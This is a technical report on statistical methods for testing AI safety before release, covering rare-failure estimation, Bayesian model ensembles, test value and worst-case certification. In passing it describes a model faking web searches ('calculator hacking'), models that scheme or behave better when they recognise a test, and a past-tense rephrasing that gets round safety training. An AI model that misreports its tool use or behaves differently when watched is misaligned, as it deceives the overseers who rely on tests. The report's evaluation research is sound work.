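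*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared safety results from a few repetitions of each prompt with results from many. The study used four models and 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Both runs described here used the setting that minimises randomness in the answers. With three repetitions per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 repetitions of the same prompts, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few repetitions hides large differences between models.

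The numbers alone don't support that explanation. Extra repetitions make an average more precise, but they shouldn't move it far in one direction when the prompts stay the same. Applying the study's scoring rule to Gemma's 100 repetitions gives about 0.88, not 0.978 (own calculation), so the scoring or the grading must also have differed between the two tests. The definition of failure also matters, because most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were incoherent answers, and only 1.3% of its answers were harmful, compared with 5.4% of Gemma's. The study does show that more repetitions reveal more prompts on which a model sometimes fails.

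A developer should say whether it counted prompts or answers. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. Users receive answers, so the rate per answer matters more to them, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of bad answers.

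### Test tasks and real use

These calculations concern the failure rate on the test tasks, which can differ from the rate in real use. Suppose a system fails in 4% of tasks of one kind and never in others. If those tasks make up a quarter of real use, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100. If they make up only 5% of the test, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 500, and the evaluator needs 1,608 clean trials instead of 321. If the test leaves them out, no number of clean trials can rule out these failures. A system that recognises a test and behaves better in it can also fail less often there than in real use, even when the tasks are realistic.

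Kaur looked for such a gap by comparing the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, by two measures of textual similarity. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

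### The limit on proving very low rates

A common requirement for civil aircraft is that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish such a low rate for software. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300 years with a thousand copies running at once.

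Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An assessor who starts with little information should expect, after a clean run of any length, only about an even chance of another clean run as long. The Beta(1, 1) prior gives the same answer. After 321 clean tasks, the chance of 321 more is almost exactly one half, and the chance of 10,000 more is about 3% (own calculation). She can be confident of a much longer clean run only if she had strong reasons for confidence before the test.

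Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such reasons without inventing a full prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives after the test.

Suppose the evaluator in the release example will say only that she is 80% sure the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and she wants to show that it is at most 1 in 100. In the worst case, the 80% probability is all at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% is just above 1 in 100. She then needs 324 clean trials, only three more than before (own calculation). So the figure of 321 barely depends on the assumption that safe systems never fail, but it depends heavily on the 80%, which has to come from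 evidence other than the trials. An assessor of conventional software may find some of that evidence in its design and development, but there is much less of it for a language model, whose developers train its behaviour instead of specifying it line by line.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some conservative priors, no amount of later success can make up for a single failure. In the example above, the worst case after a failure puts the whole 80% at a rate of exactly zero. The failure has ruled out that rate, so only the unacceptable rates remain.

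When test results may be correlated, a growing run of successes can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence if her prior evidence is weak, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This is because a mediocre system whose successes tend to follow one another could also produce a very long unbroken run.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

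Language models are faster to test than aircraft, but measuring very rare failures by repeated runs can still be impractical. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion to within about 10% would take around 100 billion runs, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures from far fewer runs.

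One approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for the increase. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered copy gives it once in 10. The researcher samples from the copy and counts each such answer as 1/1,000 of a failure, because the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it. A hundred samples contain about ten of these answers, which count as 0.01 failures, so the estimate is 0.01/100, or 1 in 10,000.

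Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by shifting the model's internal activations away from refusal. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires a grader that recognises the failures and access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

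Yang and colleagues instead retrain the copy, and have estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For the simplest events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as brute force. They used two small models and mostly simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word, because they needed to know the true probabilities to check their estimates. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). That may be accurate enough when the estimate is far below the tolerated rate, but not when it is close. They also warn that their reliability check can wrongly suggest an estimate is sound when the copy has never failed in some of the possible ways.

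Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building a copy. They use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers seem more likely to end in failure, and repeatedly move effort towards those. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, including tasks with large modern models.

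An estimate of how often a model fails can be dangerous if it is too low. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied transformers with one to four layers and found that some methods return an estimate of exactly zero when their search finds no failures. An evaluator who accepted that zero would mistake a failed search for proof of safety. The best method in their experiments depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates, and they suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be better for audits of catastrophic risk. The losses in a value-of-information calculation already account for the greater harm of a wrong release, so an evaluator who knows the size of a bias would do better to correct it than to rely on it as a safety margin.

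Extrapolating from one set of prompts to a much larger one is a separate problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour. They then use the ten riskiest queries to fit a line relating the highest risk to the number of queries, and extend it to the number expected in deployment. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

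Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than their tests, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it, but they did not test how accurate the forecasts are when that happens.

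## Using a weighted set of models to choose and read tests

The calculations so far changed one assumption at a time, such as the share of failures the grader catches or the mix of tasks in the test. An evaluator is usually unsure about all of these at once, so a clean run has several possible explanations. She can keep track of them with an ensemble, a set of candidate models of the system. Each model predicts test results and specifies whether the system is safe to release. Each has a weight, the evaluator's probability that it is the right one. The release example has an ensemble of two models, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

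### What a member contains

Each member of the set starts with an assumption about the system in real use. For a behaviour threshold this is a failure rate, and for a capability threshold it is a level of ability. The member also needs assumptions about everything that separates this quantity from the score the evaluator sees, including the link between the test and real use, and the grader's error rates. For a capability threshold, these include the elicitation gap, the difference between what testers got the system to do and what a determined user could get it to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. Testers who never tried that would have underestimated what users could obtain.

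Two members can imply the same danger but predict different test results. Suppose the evaluator in the release example splits the unsafe weight of 0.2 equally between two members, and under both the system fails in 1 real task out of 100. Under the first, the system fails just as often in the test, and the grader catches every failure. Under the second, it fails half as often in the test and the grader catches 80% of the failures, so the recorded failure rate is only 0.4 in 100. The best plan was previously 597 trials, but a clean run of that length now leaves a 1.2% probability that the system is unsafe, which is too high for release. The second member accounts for 97% of that probability. The break-even point rises from 321 trials to 636. The best plan is now about 1,100 trials, and its net value falls from 0.45 to 0.13 (own calculation).

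### Links fitted to past systems

The link is hard to estimate because an evaluator can observe it only for systems already in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with measured rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

One set of forecasts came from Challenging Prompts, a test made of real user requests on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each category of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the test failure rates and production rates of three earlier models. They used this line to predict the production rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are too few to show how reliable the line is, and the test and production rates sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from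 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers. For extremism, every model had a test failure rate of zero, although production rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

Their other method, deployment simulation, makes the test resemble real use. It takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. The failure rate among these answers is the forecast. Most of the 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models) were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

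The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Under a hypothetical limit of 10 cases per 100,000, the forecast would have supported release, and the model would then have exceeded the limit more than threefold. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the production system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

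An evaluator can use this record to build members of the set. She can give most of them links that differ from the best-fitting link by a factor of up to five in either direction, and a few of them links that differ by a factor of twenty. She shouldn't treat the record as 60 independent observations, because it covers three releases by one company and errors within a release may share a cause. The record also provides no information about grader error, because the same grader scored the simulated and the real answers. If the grader always overlooks some kind of failure, that failure would be missing from both sets of scores and the forecast would look accurate.

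Outside evaluators usually cannot access production conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider could therefore still use such forecasts but would need a wider range of links.

Some tests may have almost no link to behaviour in use. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a language model what it would do. An agent built on the same model must infer its situation from long streams of emails, files and messages, and it acts through tools instead of picking one of two or three answers. They argue that good questionnaire answers are therefore poor evidence that the agent will behave well, though they consider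 the question empirically open. An evaluator can include both possibilities in the ensemble, as with the grader that might miss every failure. If she thinks there is an even chance that an unsafe agent would give perfect answers, the likelihood ratio of a perfect score can't fall below 1/2, and she needs it to be as low as 1/25.

### Links from expert judgement

Harms that have not happened yet have no production rates to fit, so researchers ask experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and installs malware. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five tasks. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance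 of success if that task were the hardest one its language model could solve. The experts then saw each other's estimates, discussed them and revised their own.

The experts received a starting figure of 25% for a group without a language model. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The evidence for these figures is weak because only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers discarded two experts' answers because they had misunderstood the question. The estimates also cover only one of the six parts of the attack scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller version, in which experts estimate each parameter of a risk model at five levels of capability. Risk models often have tens of parameters, so the experts give their two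 rounds of estimates over a longer period.

Murray and colleagues report large disagreements between the experts. An evaluator should preserve these disagreements by including each expert's view as a separate member of the ensemble. The average of their views may be enough to choose an action today, but the value of a test depends partly on whether it could show which expert is right.

Murray and colleagues also fitted a curve to the estimates, using a statistical method that draws many curves compatible with the data. An evaluator can treat each curve as a model in her set and weight them equally. If her models also make predictions about older systems, she can use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights according to how accurate those predictions were, as she would for a new test.

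### Simulating a test before running it

Once she has members and weights, the evaluator can estimate the value of any test that the members can predict:

1. Draw a member at random, with a probability equal to its weight.
2. Use that member to simulate a result of the test.
3. Reweight all the members, as if the simulated result were real and nobody knew which member had produced it. To do this, multiply each member's weight by the probability it gave to the result, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.
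4. Add up the new weights of the unsafe members, find the action with the lowest expected loss, and record that loss.
5. Repeat these steps many times and average the recorded losses. The expected loss without the test, minus this average, is the value of the test.
6. Do the same for each candidate test, subtract the costs, and choose the test with the highest net value. If none has a positive net value, decide without testing.

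After running the chosen test, she repeats step 3 with the real result.

In step 4 she could instead record the loss that the chosen action would bring if the drawn member were true. This gives the same average but is much noisier, because a wrong release is rare and brings a very large loss. For the 400-trial plan in the release example, which is worth 0.44, the standard error after 10,000 simulations would be 0.06, compared with 0.002 when she records the expected loss (own calculation).

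### Computing time and shortcuts

The calculation is quick when each member is a formula. Comparing 50 tests with 1,000 members and 10,000 simulated results per test takes 500 million probability calculations, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. The calculation takes much longer when a member is a slow simulation.

Health economists have this problem when they calculate whether a new medical trial would be worth its cost. Their standard method simulates thousands of trial results. For each result, it runs a model of the disease and its treatment with thousands of newly drawn sets of parameters, so it needs millions of runs. Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, compared this method with four faster ones. For a chemotherapy model, the standard method took 42 days of computing time and the faster ones took 1.5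 to 7.5 minutes. For a chronic pain model, it took 155 days and the faster ones took 2.5 to 90 minutes. The faster methods gave similar answers in both cases.

One of the faster methods fits a regression curve that predicts each treatment's benefit from a summary of the trial's result. The economist can then read the expected benefit after any result off the curve. A second method reuses a single set of simulations, reweighting them as in step 3. The other two assume that new data will change the estimates in a simple, regular way, and rescale existing simulations to match. *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2016) introduced one of these, which needs only 30 to 50 full updates instead of a thousand or more.

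Each shortcut can give wrong answers when its assumptions don't hold. In a colorectal cancer model, the reweighting method gave a wrong value for a study of 1,500 people, because with that much data the probability of any exact result is close to zero under every set of parameters. Heath and colleagues therefore stress checking the assumptions. This is especially important for AI tests, since a campaign may include thousands of trials.

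Engineers often replace the slow simulation itself. Huang, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Accelerated Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design via Conditional Density Estimation and Informative Data*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to a few simulation runs that estimates the results of other runs and how uncertain those estimates are. They also rewrite the nested average as two independent ones. One application is estimating the probability that a system fails.

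### Reweighting members and moving them

Forecasters of weather and river flow also update ensembles. One common method, the particle filter, reweights the members as in step 3. After many updates, a few members may have most of the weight. The usual remedy is resampling, which copies members in proportion to their weights and drops the rest. But if a single member has nearly all the weight, resampling only makes copies of it, a loss that *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* (2026) calls unrecoverable. In weather forecasting, random changes in the simulated weather can make copies diverge again before one member dominates. A fixed AI system has no such changes, so an evaluator who resamples has to vary the copies slightly herself.

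An ensemble Kalman filter keeps the weights equal and changes the members instead. *Daily Data Assimilation of a Hydrologic Model Using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2019) describes the update as shifting and rescaling the ensemble. The size of the shift depends on how noisy the result is and how strongly the members' predictions of it correlate with the quantity of interest. *Particle filters* (2013) calls the method surprisingly robust and says it is very widely used in geophysics, where running each member forward takes most of the computing time.

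The Kalman update works best when the members' values form a single bell-shaped cluster, and they don't when a system is either safe or unsafe. Suppose a test of 100 tasks in the release example finds one failure. By Bayes' rule, the system is certainly unsafe, with a failure rate of 1%. A Kalman update would shift the average rate from 0.2% to about 0.56%, which matches neither kind of system (own calculation). *Bridging the ensemble Kalman and particle filter* (Frei and Künsch, 2012) combines the two updates, staying as close to reweighting as possible without giving a few members most of the weight. An evaluator might use a Kalman update when the quantity is a continuous ability score and simulations are slow, but she should reweight when the system is either safe or unsafe.

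### Information gain and decision value

Much of the literature on experimental design ranks tests by information gain instead of decision value. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this measure to Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 applied Claude Shannon's theory of information to experiments. Lindley measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A test's expected information gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

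A small ensemble shows how this can mislead an evaluator. It has two safe members weighted 0.4 each and two unsafe members weighted 0.1 each, and the losses are the same as in the release example.

- Test A gives one result for the first member of each pair and another result for the second. It might, for instance, reveal which of two training methods the developer used.
- Test B is one that safe members always pass and unsafe members pass 3% of the time.
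- Test C is the same, except that unsafe members pass it 5% of the time.

| Test | Information about which member is true | Information about safety | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| B | 0.67 bits | 0.67 bits | 0.2 |
| C | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits | 0 |

Test A gives the most information, but the probability that the system is unsafe is 20% after either result, so the evaluator holds the system back. If the system passes Test B, that probability falls to 0.7%, which is low enough for release. All figures are our own calculations.

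Measuring only information about safety would correctly rule out Test A but would still rate Tests B and C almost equally. A pass on Test C leaves a risk of 1.2%, just above the tolerated level, so Test C is worth nothing. Test B provides 93% of the available information about whether the system is safe, but only a quarter of the value of perfect information.

Jones and Meng (2019), in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, develop measures for choosing between two hypotheses. The one they favour is the share of a hypothesis's probability that it can be expected to lose if the other hypothesis is true:

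test information = 1 − E[ posterior probability of H₀ ÷ prior probability of H₀ | H₁ is true ]

The measure has the same value if the two hypotheses are swapped, so the designer doesn't have to guess which one is true. It is 0 for Test A, 0.96 for Test B and 0.94 for Test C (own calculation), so the last two also score almost equally here. Jones and Meng intend this, because they want a measure that suits many researchers and leave the decision rule to each researcher.

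In one of their simulations, the task was to tell two similar statistical formulas apart with 100 observations at each of five points. When the points were evenly spread, the test's average power was 7%, meaning it detected the difference 7% of the time. Designs chosen by their measures came close to the maximum power of 44%. Information gain is therefore a sensible guide for a benchmark whose results many people will use for different decisions, or when people disagree about the losses. An evaluator with one decision to make and known losses should rank tests by decision value.

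The two approaches are special cases of one general definition. In 1962 Morris DeGroot replaced entropy in Lindley's definition with a general measure of uncertainty. If that measure is the expected loss of the best available action, the gain equals the value of the test. For Test B, the expected loss falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the test's value is 0.2.

### When no member is close to the truth

Bayes' rule compares the models in the set only with each other. If all of them are wrong, more data will usually concentrate the weight on the one whose predictions are least bad, and the evaluator will become confident in that wrong model.

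Suppose the evaluator tolerates a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Her ensemble has two models of the system. In the first, which has a weight of 0.8, the system fails once in 10,000 tasks, which is acceptable. In the second, which has a weight of 0.2, it fails once in 100, which is unacceptable. The true rate is 1 in 500, twice her limit, and the tests find failures at exactly that rate. The weight of the unacceptable model falls to 11% after 1,000 trials and 2 failures, and to 0.7% after 5,000 trials and 10 failures, at which point she releases the system. After 10,000 trials and 20 failures, the weight is 0.02% (own calculation).

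A wrong ensemble also affects the choice of tests. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that the designer relies on the model both to choose the experiment and to interpret it. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) warns that if the model is wrong, Bayesian experimental design can keep choosing similar experiments and produce poor data, because it allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about whether the model is correct.

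A predictive check can expose some of these errors. Before trusting the new weights, the evaluator calculates how likely a result at least as extreme as the observed one was under each member. In the example, the acceptable member predicts an average of half a failure in 5,000 trials and the unacceptable one predicts 50. If she observes 10 failures, a result at least that far from the prediction has a probability below one in a billion under either member (own calculation), so she should reject the whole ensemble.

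But a predictive check can only find errors that show up in the data. If a system fails in real use but never in the test, it produces the same clean run that a model of a safe system predicts. Efficient designs can make checking even harder, because they often concentrate the tests on a few points where the candidate models differ most. Jones and Meng suggest spreading some tests more widely, although this gives less power to distinguish the models. After release, a developer can also compare its forecasts with real use, as Williams and colleagues did. The comparison comes too late for that system but improves the links for the next one.

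Another remedy is to add more members to the ensemble. In the example, a third member with a failure rate of 1 in 500 would have over 99.99% of the weight after 5,000 trials, even if it started with only 0.1% (own calculation). A wide ensemble therefore protects well against errors that the evaluator can imagine. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls such approaches "at best a partial solution", because the modeller must be able to write down a better model. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so an ensemble built from the known failures of GPT-5 would have had no member for it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. But calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of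 one million.

Statisticians have also changed the updating rule. A simple form of generalised Bayesian inference raises each likelihood to a power below 1, so that every result counts for less. With a power of one half, the evaluator in the example would still make the same mistake, but she would reach 0.7% after 10,000 trials instead of 5,000 (own calculation). *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead plans experiments for the worst case. An evaluator who cannot defend any set of weights could similarly plan for the worst-case model in her ensemble.

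Finally, she can keep some weight for possibilities that she has not modelled. Such a member makes no predictions, so she has to decide how it would perform in the test. The cautious assumption is that it is unsafe and passes everything. In the original release example, suppose she moves one percentage point of weight from the ordinary unsafe member to this one. Even an endless clean run would then leave odds of 1 to 80 that the system is unsafe, and she could never release it. With half a percentage point, release is possible, but the maximum value of these trials falls from 0.8 to 0.3 (own calculation). The trials can't show which of the two weights is right, so she would need another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of how the developer trained the system.

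## Choosing tests without assigning probabilities

In the previous example, whether the evaluator could ever release the system depended on half a percentage point of weight, and no trial could show what the weight should be. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2013) describes an engineering method of the same name that avoids this problem by assigning no weights to the possibilities. The method calculates the best and worst cases that the available information allows, and uses them both to reach a verdict and to choose the next test.

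### The admissible set and the three verdicts

A scenario specifies how a system responds to every input and how often each input occurs. The admissible set contains every scenario that fits what the evaluator knows or assumes, for example from physical laws, earlier tests or expert judgement. Unlike a weighted ensemble, this set usually contains infinitely many scenarios, and none counts for more than another.

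Each scenario implies a failure probability. The evaluator finds the lowest and the highest in the set and compares them with the probability she tolerates:

- If the highest is no greater than the tolerated probability, she certifies the system as safe.
- If the lowest is greater than the tolerated probability, she de-certifies it as unsafe.
- Otherwise she cannot decide without more information.

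The first two verdicts are always correct if the true scenario is in the set. The limits are also the tightest her information can support.

Suppose a grader scores the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, the average score is known to be 0.002, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. The share of failures is highest if every failure scores exactly 0.5 and every other answer scores 0, so it can be at most 0.002/0.5, or 0.4% (own calculation). An evaluator who tolerates a 1% failure rate can certify the system without knowing anything else about how the scores are distributed.

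### Steel balls and steel plates

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the method with a laboratory gun that fires steel balls 1.778 mm wide at steel plates. They count a shot as a failure if it does not perforate the plate. The plate's thickness, the angle of impact and the ball's speed vary independently within known ranges. The average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². A formula fitted to 56 real shots gives the hole's area for any combination of thickness, angle and speed.

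| Information used | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Average area, and how much each input can change the area (McDiarmid's inequality) | 66.4% |
| The same information (optimal bound) | 43.7% |
| Average area and the full formula | 37.9% |
| The same, with a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| Full formula and full distribution of the inputs | 3.8% |

McDiarmid's inequality is a standard limit on how far a quantity that depends on several independent inputs is likely to stray from its average. The fall from 66.4% to 43.7% comes entirely from better mathematics, because both figures use the same information. The later reductions come from additional information. The last row assumes that every combination of inputs within the ranges is equally likely, which leaves a single admissible scenario. An evaluator who tolerated a 5% failure probability could certify the gun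 only under that assumption, and only if she had good reason to believe it.

Researchers can also use the worst scenario to choose what to investigate next. In the scenario that gives the 37.9% bound, every ball strikes head-on at 2.289 km/s, just too slow to perforate the thickest plates, which make up 37.9% of all plates. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that reducing the uncertainty about thickness should lower the bound, but narrowing the range of speeds or reducing the maximum angle would not.

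### The most decisive experiment

To compare possible experiments, the evaluator divides the admissible set into safe and unsafe scenarios. For each experiment, she calculates the range of results possible under the safe scenarios and the range possible under the unsafe ones. A result that falls in only one range shows whether the system is safe. A result in both ranges leaves the question open, so an experiment is more decisive when its ranges overlap less. A result outside both shows that the true scenario was never in the set, so at least one of her assumptions is wrong.

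One experiment would measure the share of shots in the upper half of the speed range. In safe scenarios, this share can be anything from 0 to 100%. Owhadi and colleagues report that, if the tolerated failure probability is 10%, the share can be at most 90% in unsafe scenarios, so a higher share would prove the system safe.

That limit appears to be wrong. If every shot strikes at 30° and about 2.505 km/s, all the shots are in the upper half of the speed range, yet the failure probability can still reach 28% (own calculation from their formula). Owhadi and colleagues themselves give 28.0% as the upper bound when the angle is always 30°. The two ranges therefore overlap completely, and the experiment would be inconclusive at that tolerance. Their computer search seems to have missed the worst case, and they acknowledge having no general proof that the search converges. Such a mistake is dangerous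 because it makes a system look easier to certify than it is.

When no single experiment is likely to settle the matter, the evaluator can choose the one whose least helpful result would leave the narrowest range of failure probabilities. Owhadi and colleagues extend this to whole campaigns of experiments, which they compare to a game against the universe. The planner looks several experiments ahead and assumes that each will give its least helpful result. For the gun, they choose to measure the variance of the plates' thickness first, then the average thickness.

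### A gap between test and use

Suppose an evaluator tolerates a failure rate of at most 1% in real use, but can measure only the failure rate in tests. She is prepared to assume that the two rates differ by no more than a certain gap, so that

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + gap

The table, constructed for this report with illustrative numbers, gives the highest rate in use that she must allow for after a clean run. The second column gives 95% upper confidence limits.

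| Clean trials | Upper limit on the tested rate | Highest rate in use if the gap is at most 2 points | Highest rate in use if the gap is at most 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 321 | 0.93% | 2.93% | 1.43% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.30% | 0.80% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.03% | 0.53% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.00% | 0.50% |

If the gap could be as large as 2 percentage points, no number of clean trials is enough to certify the system. If she can show that the gap is at most 0.5 points, 598 clean trials are enough.

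Comparing the ranges leads to the same conclusion. Suppose she has run 1,000 clean trials, treats 0.3% as a firm limit on the tested rate, and still allows for a gap of up to 2 points. Safe and unsafe scenarios are both compatible with any tested rate from 0 to 0.3%, so further trials of the same kind can't settle whether the system is safe. Measuring how far the rate in use exceeds the tested rate could settle it. An excess of up to 0.7 points would certify the system, and one between 1 and 2 points would de-certify it. An excess between 0.7 and 1 point would leave the question open, and one above 2 points would show that her assumption about the gap was wrong.

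*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with a larger gap. A model schemes 5% of the time in tests, under the 10% limit, but 25% of the time in use. The paper also proves that a score averaged over test-like and ordinary contexts cannot reveal such a gap, however many runs it includes. A model that always misbehaves in one context and never in the other can have the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The evaluator therefore has to measure the two contexts separately.

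One of several ways to bound the gap uses the total variation distance between test inputs and real ones, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two distributions. If the system responds in the same way to the same input, the gap is at most this distance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses this inequality for a detector of AI-written text, but notes that a numerical guarantee requires a justified upper limit on the distance, which a small sample of real documents cannot provide without further assumptions. The bound can also be far too cautious. If 5% of real tasks are of a kind missing from the test, the bound is at least 5 percentage points, even if the system handles all of those tasks safely.

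An evaluator who knows exactly how the mix of tasks in the test sample differs from the mix in real use can correct for the difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an evaluator who samples more short sessions than long ones because they take less work to check. Weighting each session by how common it is in real use, relative to the sample, preserves the guarantee. In the experiment, this typically required 100 to 200 more samples.

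Developers can also measure the gap for a system already in use. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in their simulation on conversations from its own deployment and compared the failure rates with those in production. Because the model and the source of the conversations were the same, this isolated the error caused by the simulated environment. To apply the result to a new model, a developer has to assume that the gap will be similar, and that assumption helps define the admissible set. Whether a gap is small enough depends on the tolerated rate. The error for calculator hacking was 0.03 percentage points, or 30 per 100,000, which was large enough to breach the earlier limit of 10 per 100,000 but would hardly matter under a limit of 1%.

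### Which scenarios to admit

Worst-case bounds require no prior, but they depend heavily on which scenarios the evaluator considers possible. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times from just before each milestone, and it fails every time. The evaluator wants to show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. These failures are enough to show that for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

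Both figures rest on the assumption that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption, and holding on average isn't enough. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 10% chance of passing each. If the attempts are independent and the agent keeps its progress, it has a 1% chance of completing the task in two attempts. But if both successes depend on one hidden factor that is present in 10% of campaigns, its chance of completing the task is 10%.

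Other certificates have similar conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes one that covers only a stated range of inputs, and the developer needs a monitor to flag inputs outside that range once the system is in use.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that the worst-case method also relies on judgement about what is likely. Excluding a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while a far-fetched scenario that the evaluator includes can determine the verdict as easily as a plausible one. If she includes the possibility that a system passes every test but fails in use, she can never certify a system on the basis of tests alone. A prior lets her give that possibility some weight without letting it determine the verdict by itself.

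Bayesians also object that "cannot decide" is not an action, since someone still has to release the system or hold it back. In the gap case, if enough clean trials have shown that the tested rate is practically zero, the system is unsafe only if the gap exceeds 1 point. With the losses from the release example, the evaluator should release the system if she thinks the probability of such a gap is below 1 in 101. If she thinks it is 5%, she should hold the system back, at an expected loss of 0.95. An experiment that revealed the gap exactly would then be worth 0.95, which she can compare with its cost (own calculation). She can't calculate this value from the overlap between the safe and unsafe ranges, because the overlap doesn't show how likely an inconclusive result is.

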